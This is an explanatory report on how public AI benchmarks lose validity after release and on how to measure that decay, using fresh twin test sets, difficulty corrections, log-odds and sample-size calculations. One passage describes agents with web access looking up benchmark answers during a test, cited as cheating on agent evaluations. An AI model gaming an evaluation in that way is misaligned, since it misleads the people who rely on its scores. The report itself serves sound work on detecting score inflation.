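# How fast public AI benchmarks lose validity after release, and how to measure the decay

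## What a public benchmark is and how it can stop measuring what it did

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a surface that supported a levelling rod, and surveyors measured other heights from it. The paper defines a benchmark more fully as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that represents a task or ability, and that a community of researchers chooses as its shared basis for comparing models.

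A public benchmark's questions stay fixed, which helps people compare scores over time. But anyone can download the questions, including the people and programs that gather training data for the next generation of models. A score of 85% in the benchmark's third year may therefore not mean what it meant in the first month.

### Items, scores, leaderboards and cutoffs

Suppose a benchmark contains this question: "A baker packs 12 rolls into each box. She fills 7 boxes and has 5 rolls left over. How many rolls does she have?" The answer is 12 × 7 + 5 = 89. An item consists of the question, the stored answer (the key) and the rule for marking a reply. Here the rule might be a short program that checks whether the last number in the model's reply is 89. If the benchmark has 1,000 such items and a model gets 850 right, its score is 85%. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score.

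A language model learns its abilities from training data, which consists of web pages, books, computer code, and material that its developer writes or generates for training. According to the developer, that data includes nothing published after a date called the training cutoff.

In the older test design described by the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers trained a model on one set of examples and tested it on a second set, drawn in the same way, that the model had not seen. Statistical theory called for keeping the second set locked away, but practitioners put it on the internet, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt recounts in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Publishing the test set mattered less when models learned only from the training set supplied with the benchmark. Current models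 learn from huge crawls of the web, and outside evaluators neither know nor control what those crawls contain.

### What a valid score supports

People report a benchmark score because they expect the model to do about as well on other problems of the same kind. In this report, a score is valid when it supports the conclusion that the model can do the kind of task the benchmark tests, including tasks it has not seen.

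*Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford's AIMS Lab, splits that expectation into a short step and a long one. The short step goes from the 1,000 items to more items of the same sort. NIST, the US standards institute, uses "generalized accuracy" for the score one would expect beyond the particular items in the test. The long step goes from the items to a general property such as "mathematical reasoning". It depends on what psychologists call construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. If a set of bakery problems is a poor test of mathematical reasoning, it was equally poor on the day it came out. Decay after release shows up mainly in the short step, when a model that scores 85% on the public items would no longer score 85% on another thousand like them.

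Stanford AIMS Lab illustrates the failure with an imagined coding benchmark built from items on a popular tutorial site. Its rankings barely change between runs, and it passes every internal check. But the top models are the ones that trained on the site, so their scores reflect memorised solutions. On this account, validity depends on the conclusion someone draws from a score, not on the test alone. The same benchmark, on the same day, can lead to a sound conclusion about one model and a false one about another.

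### How validity goes after release

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) begins with two students who cannot be told apart by their exam marks. Both score 92%, but one reasoned through every question and the other had the answer key beforehand. Prior access to the answers is one of six ways a benchmark's scores can lose their meaning, and the six do not all shift scores in the same direction.

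Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items, answers or close copies in a model's training data. It can happen without bad intent. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open language models, lists three sources: web pages that quote the items, synthetic data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include the test questions.

Copies vary in how closely they match the test item. An exact copy repeats the baker question word for word, followed by the answer, 89, and developers can search for long runs of shared text and delete what they find. A paraphrase might have a florist tying 12 tulips into each of 7 bunches with 5 stems to spare, or it might put the baker into Spanish. The K2-Horizon developers acknowledge that their scan will not find either form. Other near-copies have no connection with the benchmark. An old school workbook may well ask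 about 7 cartons of 12 eggs and 5 loose ones. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training text a semantic duplicate when it shares the logical core of a test item, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds solution fragments and discussion threads, which can point toward the answer without restating the question in full.

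All of this raises scores, but only part of it grows with the benchmark's age. One distinction Angulo and colleagues make is whether withholding the benchmark would have prevented the exposure. It would have prevented exposure to copies, paraphrases and translations, so that exposure starts at release and builds up as people quote and discuss the items. It would not have prevented exposure to the egg problem, which was already in the workbook, or to the published case report that somebody later used to write a medical exam question. Such material raises the score from the first day, and anyone measuring decay has to avoid counting it as decay.

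Benchmark-specific tuning raises a score without using any test items. A developer might generate 100,000 problems about containers and leftovers, and train the model to end each reply with a bare number because the marking program looks for one. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who "crammed better for the test". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on AI measurement, likewise warns that training on a benchmark's contents or formats can lift scores above what the system would get on unseen data. Scores again go up, but how much of the rise to call false is a matter of judgement, because a model drilled on container problems can in fact solve them. The error is in reading its 95% as a measure of skill at arithmetic word problems in general.

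Repeatedly selecting the best-scoring version of a model can inflate its benchmark score even if no version was trained on the test or anything like it. Suppose a developer has fifty versions of a model, each of which would get 85% of such problems right in the long run. On any particular 1,000 items, some versions will score 86% and others 84% by luck. If the developer keeps the version with the highest score and publishes that score, it will overstate the model's ability. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied this effect, which they call overfitting due to test set reuse, in machine learning competitions where entrants could repeatedly check their progress against the same questions. The usual precaution is to choose between versions on one set of items and report results on another. NAAIMES lists failing to do this when adjusting prompts and settings among the most common and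 consequential mistakes evaluators make. Selection can also raise scores across a whole field when many groups discard whatever fails to improve their score on the same public benchmark.

A model with web access can also find the answer while the test is running. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman use the term solution contamination for cases in which a model finds information that improperly reveals the solution. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades the exposure in three levels. For the baker question, a search might return only a link whose address contains the benchmark's name, the worksheet the problem came from, or a page with both the question and the answer, 89. Looking up answers raises scores, as training-data contamination does, but it is a property of a single run. The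 same model can be clean with the network off and compromised with it on, so a benchmark's authors cannot rule it out for evaluators.

Saturation is a different problem, because it can occur even when no scores are inflated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, as when the best models all score around 40%, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. Saturation makes models harder to compare. If five models score between 97.5% and 98% on 1,000 items, the best answers only five more items correctly than the worst, and a much stronger sixth model could beat the best by at most twenty. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that if the benchmark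 was valid, saturation can mean that the task is solved.

Faulty items mostly lower scores. The answer key for the baker question might give 84 because its author forgot the loose rolls. The wording might leave it unclear whether the loose rolls count, or the marking program might accept "89" and reject "eighty-nine". *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) notes that factual questions also become unreliable once the facts change. Errors can also raise scores, as when a sloppy marking rule passes wrong answers, or when a model saw the faulty key in training and answers 84.

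Items with wrong answer keys matter more as scores rise, even if their share of the benchmark stays the same. If 40 of the 1,000 items have wrong keys, a model that scores 50% has 500 answers marked wrong, at most 40 of them because of the keys. A model that scores 95% has only 50 answers marked wrong, and as many as 40 of those may be correct. At that level, rankings depend largely on how models answer the items with wrong keys.

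### Fresh equivalent items as the yardstick

A rising total score does not show which of these causes is at work, or whether the models have simply improved. The obvious check is to compare a model's score on the public items with its score on fresh equivalent items, which are new problems of the same kind and difficulty that the model cannot have seen in training. If it scores 85% on the public items and 79% on the fresh ones, its inflation gap is 6 percentage points. The decay rate is the amount this gap grows per year of the benchmark's age.

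The check follows from the definition of validity, because a public score is supposed to indicate performance on unseen tasks of the same kind. How well the check works depends on what made the benchmark lose validity.

| Cause | Effect on the public score | Effect on the score for fresh equivalent items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contamination by copies and paraphrases | Up | Little or none |
| Near-copies written independently | Up | Often up as well |
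| Benchmark-specific tuning | Up | Up in part |
| Repeated selection | Up | None, since the luck does not carry over |
| Look-up during the test | Up | None while the new items stay offline |
| Saturation | Top models bunch together | Top models bunch together |
| Faulty items | Mostly down | Depends on the new set's own faults |

The comparison best suits contamination, tuning and selection, because each makes a model look better on the particular public questions, or on their style, than its wider skill warrants. Tuning is harder to detect this way. A faithful set of new bakery problems shares the format of the old ones, so a model drilled on that format does well on both, and the gap between the two scores understates how inflated they are. Contamination can have the same effect. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to unseen items of the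 same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. A small gap is therefore good evidence against memorised answers but weaker evidence of general ability.

The gap between scores on old and new items does not show whether a benchmark is saturated or has faulty items. If the best models score 98% on both sets, the gap is zero and neither set can rank them. If both sets have wrong keys for 4% of their items, a perfect model would score 96% on each, and the gap is again zero. If the new set has fewer faulty items than the old one, scores on the new set are higher, which shrinks the gap and can hide real inflation in the old scores. People have to inspect items to find the faulty ones, so contamination and bad questions need separate treatment in a case such as SWE-bench Verified, a retired coding benchmark.

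### Release, cutoff and day of the test

The benchmark's release date, the model's training cutoff, and the date someone ran the test determine which of these causes can operate. People often confuse these dates.

Suppose a benchmark is released on 1 March 2024, and an evaluator tests two models on it on 1 February 2026. Model A went on sale in May 2024, after the benchmark's release, but its training cutoff was in December 2023, before the items were public. It is therefore a pre-release model and cannot have learned from the benchmark. Model B has a training cutoff in June 2025, so its data could include about fifteen months of copies and discussion of the benchmark.

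If the evaluator leaves web access on, the difference between the two models largely disappears, because both can reach nearly two years' worth of pages about the benchmark despite Model A's early cutoff. The benchmark's relevant age is the time from release to training cutoff for contamination, and from release to the day of the test for look-up, so a decay rate "per year" is ambiguous unless its author says which age it uses.

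Even with the network off, an early cutoff does not guarantee a valid score. Model A's developer had two months between the benchmark's release and the model's launch, and could have chosen the best-scoring of several finished versions in that time. The items may also be older than the benchmark, if its authors took them from past exams or published reports that were already online in 2023. A question that asks for a prediction tests recall if the outcome was known before the cutoff, even if the question was written last week. Finally, the cutoff is reported by the developer, and may describe only the main body of training text and leave out newer material from later stages of training.

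## Choosing the quantity to measure and the number of items needed

The 6-point inflation gap in the earlier example, 85% on the public items against 79% on fresh ones, is accurate only if the two sets are equally hard. New problems written to match old ones rarely have exactly the same difficulty. If the new set is harder, even a model that had no exposure to the benchmark will score lower on it, and an evaluator who relies on the raw difference will report inflation where there is none.

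### Correcting the gap for difficulty

Pre-release models, which cannot have learned from the benchmark, offer a way to measure the difference in difficulty. Any difference between their scores on the two sets comes from chance or from the items themselves. Subtracting it gives the corrected quantity:

inflation gap = (public score − fresh score) for the tested model − (public score − fresh score) for pre-release models

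Suppose pre-release models average 44% on the public bakery problems and 41% on the fresh ones. The fresh set is 3 points harder, so only 3 points of the tested model's 6-point gap are inflation. Subtracting this difference also removes any advantage from near-copies of the problems that predate the benchmark, provided both groups of models saw them.

The correction can be large, and it can lower or raise the estimated effect of contamination. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared original and paraphrased items on four benchmarks. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely ending for a short passage, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases because the rewording made the items harder for all models. Without the second term, the audit would have reported widespread contamination on HellaSwag.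 In an experiment in *CleanScore* (2026), the correction raised the estimate. A model trained on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scored 61.0% on the trained wording and 57.0% on fresh versions, a difference of 4 points. Before the training, it had scored 46.0% and 48.5%, so the fresh versions were a little easier and the training had moved the difference by 6.5 points.

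Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It assumes that the harder items would lower the tested model's score as much as they lower the pre-release models' scores. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, a study of forecasting questions, Zhang and Stadie (2026) explain that the comparison model need not be as strong as the tested one, since constant differences in performance cancel out, but the differences between the two sets of questions must affect both models in the same way. With a carefully matched comparison model, they found no significantly positive leakage estimate for any model they tested. When they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, the estimate for their main target model rose to 0.055 on their scale of forecasting error, a false alarm they call the weak-control trap.

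Benchmark auditors run into this problem easily because pre-release models are weak and scarce. Among 12 models and 11 benchmarks, Xiao and Cheng found no pre-release model for nine of the benchmarks. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) had three old models to check the difficulty of their fresh questions, and the margin of error for two of them was 7 to 8 points. They had to give these models example questions and allow them several answers. A model that gets 1% right on both sets is almost useless for this check because its score cannot fall by 3 points.

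*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) replaces the single correction with a curve. It tests 20 reference models on both sets and fits a curve that predicts a model's public score from its fresh score. In the paper's illustration, a model that scores 60% on the fresh set should score 37% on the public one but scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. The curve works for both strong and weak models, but nobody can guarantee that the reference models' own public scores aren't inflated. If they all are, the curve includes that inflation, and the method measures only how much more inflated a model's score is than theirs.

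### From a gap to a rate

With the benchmark's age counted up to the model's training cutoff, the formula for the decay rate is:

decay rate = (gap at the later cutoff − gap at the earlier cutoff) ÷ years between the cutoffs

If the gap is 2 points for a model with a training cutoff one year after the benchmark's release, and 6 points for a model with a cutoff three years after, the gap grows by 2 points a year.

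Testing one model once on a single fresh set measures the gap at only one time, which isn't enough to calculate a rate. Dividing a 6-point gap by three years gives 2 points a year, but this assumes the gap started at zero and grew steadily. It might instead have jumped to 6 points in the first six months, when developers began tuning for the benchmark, and stayed there.

Testing many models with different cutoffs doesn't fully solve this, because later models differ in skill as well as exposure. Skill can shrink the score gap between old and fresh problems, because a strong model solves the fresh ones anyway and gains little from having seen the old ones. Model size can widen the gap, since Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found in *Hubble* that models with 8 billion parameters memorised test items after fewer copies than models with 1 billion. Xiao and Cheng estimated the effect of exposure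 from 69 models of various dates. Their estimate for GSM8K was positive (1.72) when they weighted all items equally and negative (−0.78) when they weighted them by precision. They got a stable estimate only from a benchmark released midway through the range of cutoffs, where models on either side of the release date overlapped in ability.

Three kinds of design can separate skill from exposure. One compares models from the same developer with different training cutoffs, ideally models that are otherwise alike. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) does this with PIT-4B, a family of small models whose training data stop at successive years. The analysis uses separate baselines for each item and each year to account for difficulty and general improvement, then tests for any extra gain on a benchmark's items just after its release. The researchers found none. The models did not assign higher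 probability to the right answers, and accuracy on the items the researchers were most concerned about fell by 1.1 points. They add that sparse yearly sampling cannot rule out leakage. The result also covers only their own small models, and commercial developers may tune for benchmarks in ways that the PIT-4B developers did not.

Another design holds the model fixed and varies the age of the items. If an examining body or a benchmark's maintainers produce a comparable new set each year, an evaluator can test one model on the sets from two years, one year and one month before its cutoff. Because the model's skill is the same throughout, consistently higher scores on the older sets suggest exposure, as long as the sets are equally hard. The evaluator can check their difficulty by testing models that predate all of them.

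The most direct design uses models with known training data. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same text and added test items to the training data of one model in each pair, inserting each item between 0 and 256 times at random. Because chance decided which items went in, neither model skill nor item difficulty can explain a difference in accuracy between inserted and omitted items. On three of the benchmarks, accuracy rose after a single copy, mostly without any gain on omitted items. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed the published results and estimated the effect at about 1 point for one copy, 21 points for sixteen and 40 points for 256.

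Those figures are in points per copy, whereas a decay rate is in points per year. Converting one into the other requires knowing how many copies accumulate in a year and how the developer handles them. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies had less effect in a larger training corpus, and that models forgot items that appeared only in the first quarter of training. A similar caution applies to *LeakScale* (2026), which exposes models to opposite halves of a benchmark so that each half serves as a control for the other. It measures the effect of a controlled dose, not of naturally occurring contamination on the web.

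### Why percentage points mislead near the ceiling

Because later models score higher, any comparison across years also depends on whether the drop is measured in percentage points or as a relative increase in errors. A model that falls from 70% to 62% loses 8 points, while one that falls from 95% to 93% loses 2. But the second model's error rate rises by 40%, from 5% to 7%, compared with about 27% for the first.

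Converting the scores to log-odds puts the two falls on the same scale. The log-odds of a score are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers.

| Public score | Fresh score | Fall in points | Log-odds, public | Log-odds, fresh | Fall in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 62% | 8 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 93% | 2 | 2.94 | 2.59 | 0.36 |

In both cases the odds of a right answer drop by about 30%.

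The choice of scale can change the sign of a corrected gap. Suppose pre-release models score 45% on the public set and 40% on the fresh one, and a strong new model scores 90% and 87%. In points, the corrected gap is 3 − 5 = −2, so the new model seems to have no inflation. In log-odds, the harder fresh items lower the old models' score by 0.20, and the same drop would take the new model from 90% to 88%. It scored 87%, so about a point of inflation remains. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that this problem applies to difference-in-differences generally. The parallel-trends assumption may hold on one scale and fail on another unless treatment is assigned almost at random or outcomes would have stayed stable without it. Evaluators therefore have to justify their choice of scale.

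Some evidence favours log-odds. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) recounts that researchers built new test sets for image classifiers and found that, across many kinds of model, the log-odds of accuracy on the old and new sets fall close to a straight line. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) adopted the scale because it gave the best linear fit. Whether language models follow the same line on a given benchmark needs checking with the models at hand.

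This weakens the common claim that the strongest models show no gap. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) compared scores on GSM8K with scores on GSM1k, a new set of similar problems, and concluded that frontier models show minimal signs of overfitting. For a model scoring near 95%, a drop of a point or two would look minimal but could be equivalent to a drop of 5 or 8 points for a lower-scoring model. The claim may be true, but a small gap in points near the ceiling is poor evidence for it.

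Relative drops, which divide the fall by the original score, exaggerate the contrast further. *BenchChecker* (2026), which removes bug-fixing tasks whose solutions a model probably saw in training, reports that the drop on SWE-bench Verified shrank from 42.5% for 2023 models to 5.2% for 2025 models. But the same fall of 0.36 in log-odds is a relative drop of 29% for a model that solves 5% of tasks and 8% for one that solves 80%. Rising scores alone would therefore produce a good part of this trend, though probably not all of it.

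Difficulty accounts for some of the remaining drop in score. The top entry in *BenchChecker* solved 394 of all 500 tasks (78.8%) and 130 of the 174 left after filtering (74.7%). These 174 tasks are harder, with 14% in the band that takes a person one to four hours, compared with 8% of the full set. Reweighting the entry's results on them to match the full set's mix of difficulty bands gives 77.6%, which reduces the drop from 4.1 points to 1.2.

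### How many items a measurement needs

Each score is also uncertain, because the benchmark's items are only a sample of the questions its authors might have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. For a model with accuracy *p* on both sets, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ public items + *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ fresh items]

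The GSM8K test set has 1,319 public items, and GSM1k has 1,205 fresh ones. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 3 points. For two exams of 30 questions each, such as successive years of the American mathematics contest AIME, it is about 20 points, so a model could score 80% on the old exam and 63% on the new one by luck alone.

Planning a study takes more items than these margins suggest, since a true gap just as large as the margin would go undetected about half the time. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the stated size. The number of items per set is then

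(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ gap²

Detecting a 5-point gap at 80% accuracy requires 7.84 × 0.32 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,000, items in each set. Halving the gap to 2.5 points quadruples the requirement to about 4,000. The software library *evalci* (2026) does such calculations, including for correlated results.

Correcting for difficulty adds error. If the pre-release models score about 50%, and their results on individual items are unrelated to the tested model's, the margin in the GSM8K example grows from 3 points to 5. In practice, the same items tend to be hard for different models, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces the margin to 3.6 points. A rate is harder to estimate precisely than a single gap. Two gaps with independent margins of 3 points, measured for cutoffs a year apart, give a rate with a margin of more than 4 points a year. Spreading the cutoffs over three years reduces this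 margin to about 1.5 points a year.

When Zhang and Stadie find no significant gap, they also report the smallest effect the test would probably have detected, which is 2.8 times the standard error. For sets the size of GSM8K and GSM1k, that is about 4.5 points, so the test could easily miss a gap of 2 or 3 points.

### Pairs, repeated runs and pooled models

Pairing each public item with its own fresh version can reduce the number of items needed. If a model finds the baker problem easy, it will probably find the florist version easy too, so comparing the two cancels much of the variation in difficulty. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two results, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 500 pairs instead of 1,000 items per set. A twin set that matches the benchmark only as a whole has no such pairs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) describes a similar case, in which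 one model takes this year's exam and another takes last year's, and part of the difference may come from one exam being easier. However, the closer a fresh item is to the original, the more likely it is that memorizing the original helps a model with both, which hides the inflation.

Any pairing requires results for each item, which leaderboards seldom publish. OpenEval, the archive that accompanies *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, holds more than 10 million item-level responses.

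A model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions. Miller gives an example in which difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Two runs cut the variance by a third and six runs cut it by five-ninths, but no number of runs cuts it by more than two-thirds. If the same proportions held for a pair of 30-item exams, their 20-point margin would never fall much below 12 points.

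Wang shows the combined effect of pairing and averaging on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems. For two models scoring near 50%, the smallest significant difference is 11 points without either method, 8 points with one of them, and 2 to 4 points with both.

Counting repeated runs, or ten variants of one problem, as separate items makes the standard error too small. Miller found that on one reading benchmark, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Such mistakes seem widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026) as finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

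Pooling over models is similarly limited because they all answer the same items. Averaging the gap over 20 models smooths out the peculiarities of each and can reveal a pattern too faint to see in any one of them. But if the fresh set happens to be 4 points harder, every model's gap includes those 4 points, so the average is off by 4 points even though it looks precise. Dekoninck and colleagues allow for this by resampling both the reference models and the items when they compute uncertainty. Models that share training data or were built on one another also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

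### The available designs

The methods differ mainly in where the fresh items come from. Comparing items from before and after a model's cutoff takes little work, but *Test of Time* (2025) found that the result depends heavily on how the questions are constructed. Performance did not fall after the cutoff on questions that a language model wrote from papers known to be in the training data. Regularly refreshed benchmarks avoid old items altogether, but *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeatedly writing and checking items by hand is prohibitively expensive, and that quality is hard to guarantee when construction is automated.

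| Design | What it compares | What it assumes | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh twin of an old test | Public items and newly written ones | Equal difficulty, or older models good enough to correct for it | Writing and checking a thousand or more items |
| Before and after the cutoff | One model's scores on older and newer items | No other change in the items, or in the model's knowledge of the subject, at the cutoff | Little, if the items carry dates |
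| New exams and live benchmarks | Successive editions of a test | Editions of equal difficulty | New items every season, often few at a time |
| Hidden test set | Published and unpublished items from one pool | A random split, and no leaks since | Years of hosting and running the tests |
| Recall checks and altered questions | Original items and reworded or renumbered versions | Changes that leave difficulty alone but defeat memory | Little, since software can make the changes |

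## Writing a fresh twin of an old test

A twin set is a new test that researchers write to match an existing public one. The method is older than today's language models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built twins of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks in which a model has to name the object in a picture. Researchers had tuned models against the same test images for almost ten years, so there was reason to suspect that repeated selection had inflated the scores.

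### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues repeated the original work as closely as they could. They took new pictures from the same sources, a collection called Tiny Images for CIFAR-10 and the photo site Flickr for ImageNet, and used only Flickr photographs from about the same years as the originals. Two of them labelled the new CIFAR-10 images, a job students had done for the original test. For ImageNet, they hired online workers, gave them instructions modelled on the original ones, and asked which photographs showed a given object. The new tests had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

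Every model did worse on the new images. Scores fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model fell from 83% to 72%. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues estimated that the ImageNet drop equaled about five years of progress in the field. A year earlier, their *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), which tested only CIFAR-10, had reported drops of 4 to 10 points.

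They split the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = inflation from reusing the test + difference in difficulty + sampling luck

Luck could not account for much, since a set of 10,000 images has a margin of error of at most one point. To choose between the other two parts, the researchers compared models of different ages. Later models had been tuned more on the same test images, so inflation should have given them larger drops, but it didn't. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test came with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set.

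The CIFAR-10 figure is steep partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Recht and colleagues found that the probit scale, a close relative of log-odds, fit better. On that scale, the best model (98.4% to 95.5%) and a much weaker one (85.6% to 73.1%) both fell by 0.45, so the drop was about even across models rather than smaller for the better ones. The researchers acknowledge that an even drop could still reflect overfitting that affects all models alike. Ruling that out would require test images set aside at random from the original pool, and they knew of none.

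They base their argument that the new images are harder on a further experiment. For each candidate photograph, they recorded the share of workers who had picked it as showing the object. They then built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool, each with a different range of shares, and checked the labels in all three.

| How they chose the photographs | Average share of workers who picked them | Change in accuracy from the original test |
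| --- | --- | --- |
| To match the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often picked | 93% | +2.1 points |

A choice that most readers would take for a detail of data cleaning thus moved scores by 14 points.

Even the matched set did not match the original benchmark in clarity. The shares came from as few as ten workers per photograph, so some photographs got a high share by luck. This happens more often among raw search results, where many candidates are poor, than in a finished benchmark. A new photograph with a share of 70% was therefore likely to be less clear than an old one with the same share. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, remeasured the shares and corrected for this bias. After the correction, only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained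 unexplained. Using the raw drop as a measure of decay would have overstated the decay at least threefold.

### Writing and matching the new items

For a language benchmark, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Find out how the original authors wrote their items, and copy the method.
2. Match the new items to the old ones in difficulty.
3. Have other people solve and review every new item.
4. Test whether people or software can tell the two sets apart.
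5. Score pre-release models on both sets, to measure any difference in difficulty that is left.
6. Score current models on both sets, with the same prompt and the same marking rule.

GSM1k, the twin of the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, is the best-documented example. Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI hired people to write the problems and forbade them to use chatbots, so that no model would influence the test. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to produce a new one of similar difficulty, with a setting the writer had not used before and a positive whole number as the answer. In one of the new problems, a street performer breaks three guitar strings a week at $3 each, and the task is to calculate what he spends on strings in a year ($468).

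The researchers matched the new problems to GSM8K's by number of steps and size of answer. GSM8K's solutions have a tag around each calculation, so the researchers could count the steps in each problem automatically and then ask for new problems in the same proportions. They matched answer size because language models do worse with larger numbers even when the problem is otherwise the same. The new answers tended to be slightly too large, so the researchers discarded problems until the spread of answer sizes was as close to GSM8K's as they could get it.

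Reviewing removed more drafts than matching did. Experienced annotators first checked each problem. A separate group then solved it without seeing the answer, and the problem was dropped if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed the second solve and 1,375 passed a final audit. The finished set has 1,205 problems, though the first version of the paper gives 1,250. The project cost about $180,000 including the checks, or roughly $150 per problem in the finished set. A twin of a test for specialists would presumably cost far more per problem.

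Carefully reviewing the twin can also hide some score inflation. GSM8K contains a few likely errors, and the twin probably contains fewer if two people have independently solved each of its problems.

Some authoring methods cannot be copied. Haimes and colleagues, of Apart Research, set out to make a twin of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a popular belief. TruthfulQA has two batches of questions. The first, called "adversarial", is what remained of a larger batch after removing the questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. The second was inspired by the first but not filtered. OpenAI no longer offers that version of GPT-3, so nobody can filter new questions in the same way. Haimes and colleagues made a twin of only the misconceptions category within the unfiltered batch. They based each new question on one drawn at random from the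 original set, and called the result Retro-Misconceptions.

Their findings therefore apply to only part of TruthfulQA, and perhaps not the most important part. The adversarial questions are harder for models related to GPT-3, and a developer trying to raise a TruthfulQA score may have focused on them.

### Testing whether the sets can be told apart

If the new items look different from the old ones, they may also differ in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues showed sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, to 19 people who had not written any of the problems, and paid them for finding the odd one out. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The margin of error is about 2.3 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

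Haimes and colleagues set a stricter standard. They required a twin to pass four tests, and they would not use one that failed any of them at the usual 5% level:

- Models that predate the benchmark must score about the same on both sets.
- A small language model, BERT, trains on four-fifths of the items with their labels ("original" or "new") and must then do no better than chance at sorting the remaining fifth.
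- Software turns each item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average similarity between items must be no more unusual in either set than it would be if the items had been shuffled between the two at random.
- People study ten labelled items from each set, then look at ten groups of three and try to pick out the new one.

| Test | Result | What identical sets would give |
| --- | --- | --- |
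| Score difference, GPT-NeoX 20B | −1.3 ± 2.8 points | 0 |
| Score difference, Babbage-002 | −1.2 ± 7.4 points | 0 |
| Score difference, Davinci-002 | −3.3 ± 8.0 points | 0 |
| BERT sorting old from new | 53.7 ± 3.3% correct | 50% |
| People finding the new item | 31.3 ± 7.1% correct | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o finding the new item | 28.0 ± 9.0% correct | 33.3% |
| Similarity of meaning | 6.7% for the old set, 93.5% for the new | Anything not close to 0% or 100% |

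Retro-Misconceptions passed all four tests, although the result on the similarity test was fairly close. The researchers got it to pass by rewriting items after each round, based on which words had identified items as new, which items were unlike the rest, and how closely the items in each set resembled one another.

Passing these tests means only that they detected no difference, which is more likely with few items. If people score 31.3% with a margin of 7 points, the true rate could be 38%, which would mean that the new items do stand out a little. Repeatedly revising a set against the same checks also tunes it to them, so it can pass without matching the old test in other respects.

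Haimes and colleagues found evidence that GSM1k is distinguishable from GSM8K, even though people scored near chance at telling the two apart. This is less damaging than it sounds, partly because GSM1k has many more items than one category of TruthfulQA, which gives a test a better chance of catching a small difference. A classifier could also separate two sets of arithmetic problems by their brand names and prices, which need not make either set harder. Haimes and colleagues say that comparing difficulty and adding a simple human check would probably be enough, given enough pre-release models of varying strength.

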